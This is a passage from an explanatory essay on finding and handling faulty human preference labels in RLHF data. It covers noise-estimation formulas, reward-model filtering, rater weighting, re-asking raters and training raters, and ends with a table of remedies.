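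Fujisawa and colleagues tested this method on pairs of film-review texts after deliberately reversing some of the labels. The estimates were accurate when up to 20 per cent of the labels were reversed. When 40 per cent were reversed, the estimate was only 24 per cent, but 93 per cent of the flagged labels were indeed reversed. Changing one setting could raise the estimate to 44 per cent. For the original HH-RLHF labels, the method estimated that about 25 per cent were wrong. Chatbots trained without the flagged labels did better under every training method the researchers tried, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to the one recorded as preferred in the test data.

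A label can have a low p without being wrong, because people sometimes disagree about close calls. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the chatbot can fit the true preferences exactly and that wrong labels then have a probability close to zero. At the usual setting, their formula simplifies to:

estimated share wrong = 1 − (mean of p × mean of p²) / mean of p³

Suppose that in every pair, 70 per cent of people honestly prefer one answer and 30 per cent the other, and the chatbot has learned this perfectly. Then p is 0.7 for 70 per cent of the labels and 0.3 for the rest. The formula gives 1 − (0.58 × 0.37) / 0.248, or about 13.5 per cent, although no label is wrong. Removing that share of the labels would delete nearly half of the votes for the less popular answer and raise the other answer's share from 70 to 81 per cent, so the cleaned data would overstate how strongly people prefer it.

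The film-review test couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers had already removed the pairs whose two texts were close in quality. They also found nearly all the reversed labels in a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4's answers had replaced poor ones, but the answers in those pairs were probably easy to tell apart too.

Many of the labels the method flagged in the original HH-RLHF came from harmful requests where both answers provided the information. A rater who thought the chatbot should refuse had no good choice, and two sensible raters could have chosen differently. Reversing such a label wouldn't make it right, but the developer could delete the pair or let raters say that neither answer is acceptable. The better GPT-4 results suggest that deletion helped here, but they come from one AI rater, so they don't show that people would prefer the new chatbots.

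### A second reward model as referee

A developer can use a separate reward model, rather than the model in training, to decide which labels to keep. Djuhera and colleagues did this with the reward model that had favoured the chosen answer in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs in four public datasets. They kept a pair only if this model scored the chosen answer higher and an AI judge rated the prompt good or excellent. They also applied several smaller filters.

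The resulting dataset of 170,000 pairs was 37 per cent smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Two chatbots trained on it did slightly better on average across 14 benchmarks but worse at following instructions and writing code. The filters had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information. The researchers then added 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality. The final version had 30 per cent fewer pairs than TuluDPO, and all eight chatbots they tried did better on average when trained on it.

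This is good evidence that the mixture works well as training data, but weak evidence that the deleted labels were wrong. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and don't measure which answer people prefer. The filters also changed the mix of subjects and the quality of the prompts.

Comparing labels with a second reward model tests convergent validity. Treating every disagreement as a rater's mistake turns the comparison into a test of criterion validity, with the reward model taken as the truth. Nothing justifies treating the reward model this way, and even one with perfect scores would disagree with many labels on pairs of responses that are close in quality.

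If the raters and the second reward model share a bias, the filter won't remove it and can make it stronger. Suppose the shorter answer is better in each of 1,000 pairs, but raters chose the longer one in 600. Suppose also that the second reward model favours length and scores the longer answer higher in 80 per cent of pairs, whichever answer the rater chose. The filter then keeps 480 of the 600 wrong labels and only 80 of the 400 right ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 60 to 86 per cent. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with another reward model, but that offers little reassurance if both models learned from similar labels.

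### Giving unreliable raters less weight

Weighting is a gentler alternative to deletion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying the penalty for each label by a weight that reflects how consistent the rater or the item is. The developer can also add a consistency factor, s, for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A = s × (r_A − r_B)

With s = 1 and a score gap of 1.2, the rater chooses A 77 per cent of the time, as in the ordinary model. With s = 0.5 this falls to 65 per cent, and with s = 0 the rater chooses at random. Lancsar and Louviere had this kind of model in mind when they said that random utility theory may cope with odd responses. Nobody has to set a cutoff for carelessness, and labels from an erratic rater still carry some weight.

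The developer should estimate s from repeated items and damaged copies. Estimating it from agreement with other raters would penalise consistent raters with unusual tastes, such as the minority who prefer paragraphs to bullet points. Even a good estimate of s measures only consistency, so a rater who always chooses the longer answer would get the highest weight.

### Asking again without giving the answer away

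If a label might be a slip, the developer can ask the rater again. This can go wrong, as it did in a heart-failure survey by Genie and colleagues. In a practice question, 626 patients could choose no device or one of two implanted devices that carried risks and offered no benefit. Of these patients, 340 chose a device. The researchers showed a random half of them a message that the device would not help and could kill them or cause complications, then let them answer again. Of that half, 71% still chose a device.

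The corrective message also changed patients' answers to later questions, in which the devices did offer benefits. The predicted chance of choosing no device rose from 10 to 18 per cent, and choices became about 25 per cent less consistent. The loss of consistency came mainly from the 20 per cent of patients most sensitive to risk. The message may have drawn their attention to risks they had overlooked, or they may have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

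The experiment had no group that answered the question a second time without seeing the message, so we can't tell how many of the 29 per cent who switched would have switched anyway. In early interviews, three of six patients chose a device, and all three called their choice a mistake when an interviewer asked about it. Face-to-face questions may be better at uncovering mistakes, or they may put more pressure on patients to say they made one.

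For preference labels, it is safer to show the rater the same pair again later, with the answers swapped and no comment. If the original rater is unavailable, new raters can judge the pair without seeing the old label. New raters are also the best check on labels that a model has flagged. The auditor mixes flagged pairs with ordinary ones and gives each pair to several new raters. If they agree with the original label only 10 per cent of the time, the label was probably a mistake or a very unusual opinion. At 45 per cent, the pair was a close call and the label should stay.

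Asking raters again can't produce a preference they don't have. A third score for a polite reply to "Hello" would be as arbitrary as the first two. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving such exchanges out, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable. When an answer is good in one way and bad in another, they recommend separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. They would also let raters say they can't judge, without penalty.

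### Training raters to fit the model

A more ambitious approach is to change how people choose, so that their labels fit the model the developer already uses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then chose between pairs of short paths.

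The researchers considered two main models of how people choose. In the partial-return model, people compare the points earned along each path, while in the regret model they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin while driving away from the destination can therefore be preferred under partial return but not under regret.

The researchers trained ten people to use partial return and ten to use regret. Each group followed its assigned model significantly more closely than an untrained group did. Both groups played the same game for the same points, so the close fit shows that the training worked but is little evidence of which model describes people's ordinary choices.

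Because the game's scoring was known, the researchers could also check what a computer learned from the labels. Regret training led to near-optimal driving more often than no training. Partial-return training led to it less often, even though the labels fitted the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because some scoring systems can't be told apart using partial-return labels. When people trained on this game then judged a different one, regret training no longer improved the fit, but the computer still learned better scores. A better fit therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward function, though the groups were tiny and the researchers judged the learning results by eye.

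Changing only the question had smaller effects, and sometimes unintended ones. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model.

Raters of chatbot answers have no published scoring system, so a developer who trains them can't check the result against one. If the developer teaches raters to choose the answer with more words, their labels will pass the consistency tests and be easy for a reward model to predict, but they will contain no information about what the raters want.

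Training raters can still be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their wishes, and a developer may have good reasons to tell raters to put accuracy before style. But consistency after training mainly shows that raters can apply the rule. To learn whether people like the outcome, the developer should ask untrained people to compare answers from chatbots trained on each set of labels.

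### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on why a label failed. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight labels that reflect no preference, improve the question when people construct a preference on the spot, and repair the task or screen raters when the measurement has failed. The table extends this to the other tests.

| Failure | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rater does no better than chance on several damaged copies | Whether the damage was obvious | Exclude the rater's labels |
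| A rater fails one damaged copy | The rater's reason | Ask again, and keep the other labels |
| Repeats disagree on trivial items | Whether the same raters are consistent elsewhere | Drop those items |
| Repeats disagree on contested items | Which quality the rater had in mind each time | Ask about each quality separately |
| Labels favour one side of the screen | The same pairs in both orders | Average over both orders |
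| Preferences stay flat as errors increase | Whether raters can find the errors | Give them sources, or hire specialists |
| Raters reward empty length | Whether they change their minds when the padding is pointed out | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
| Raters read "helpful" differently | Interviews | Define the word, and keep the raters |
| Cycles appear only in pooled labels | Each rater's own choices | Model groups of raters separately |
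| A model finds a label unlikely | Judgments from new raters | Change the label only if they clearly disagree with it |

The developer should choose the rule for removing, reweighting or re-asking labels before seeing how it affects the results, and release any excluded labels with a flag. Readers can judge the exclusions in the Norwegian oil-spill survey because the researchers published the results with and without them.
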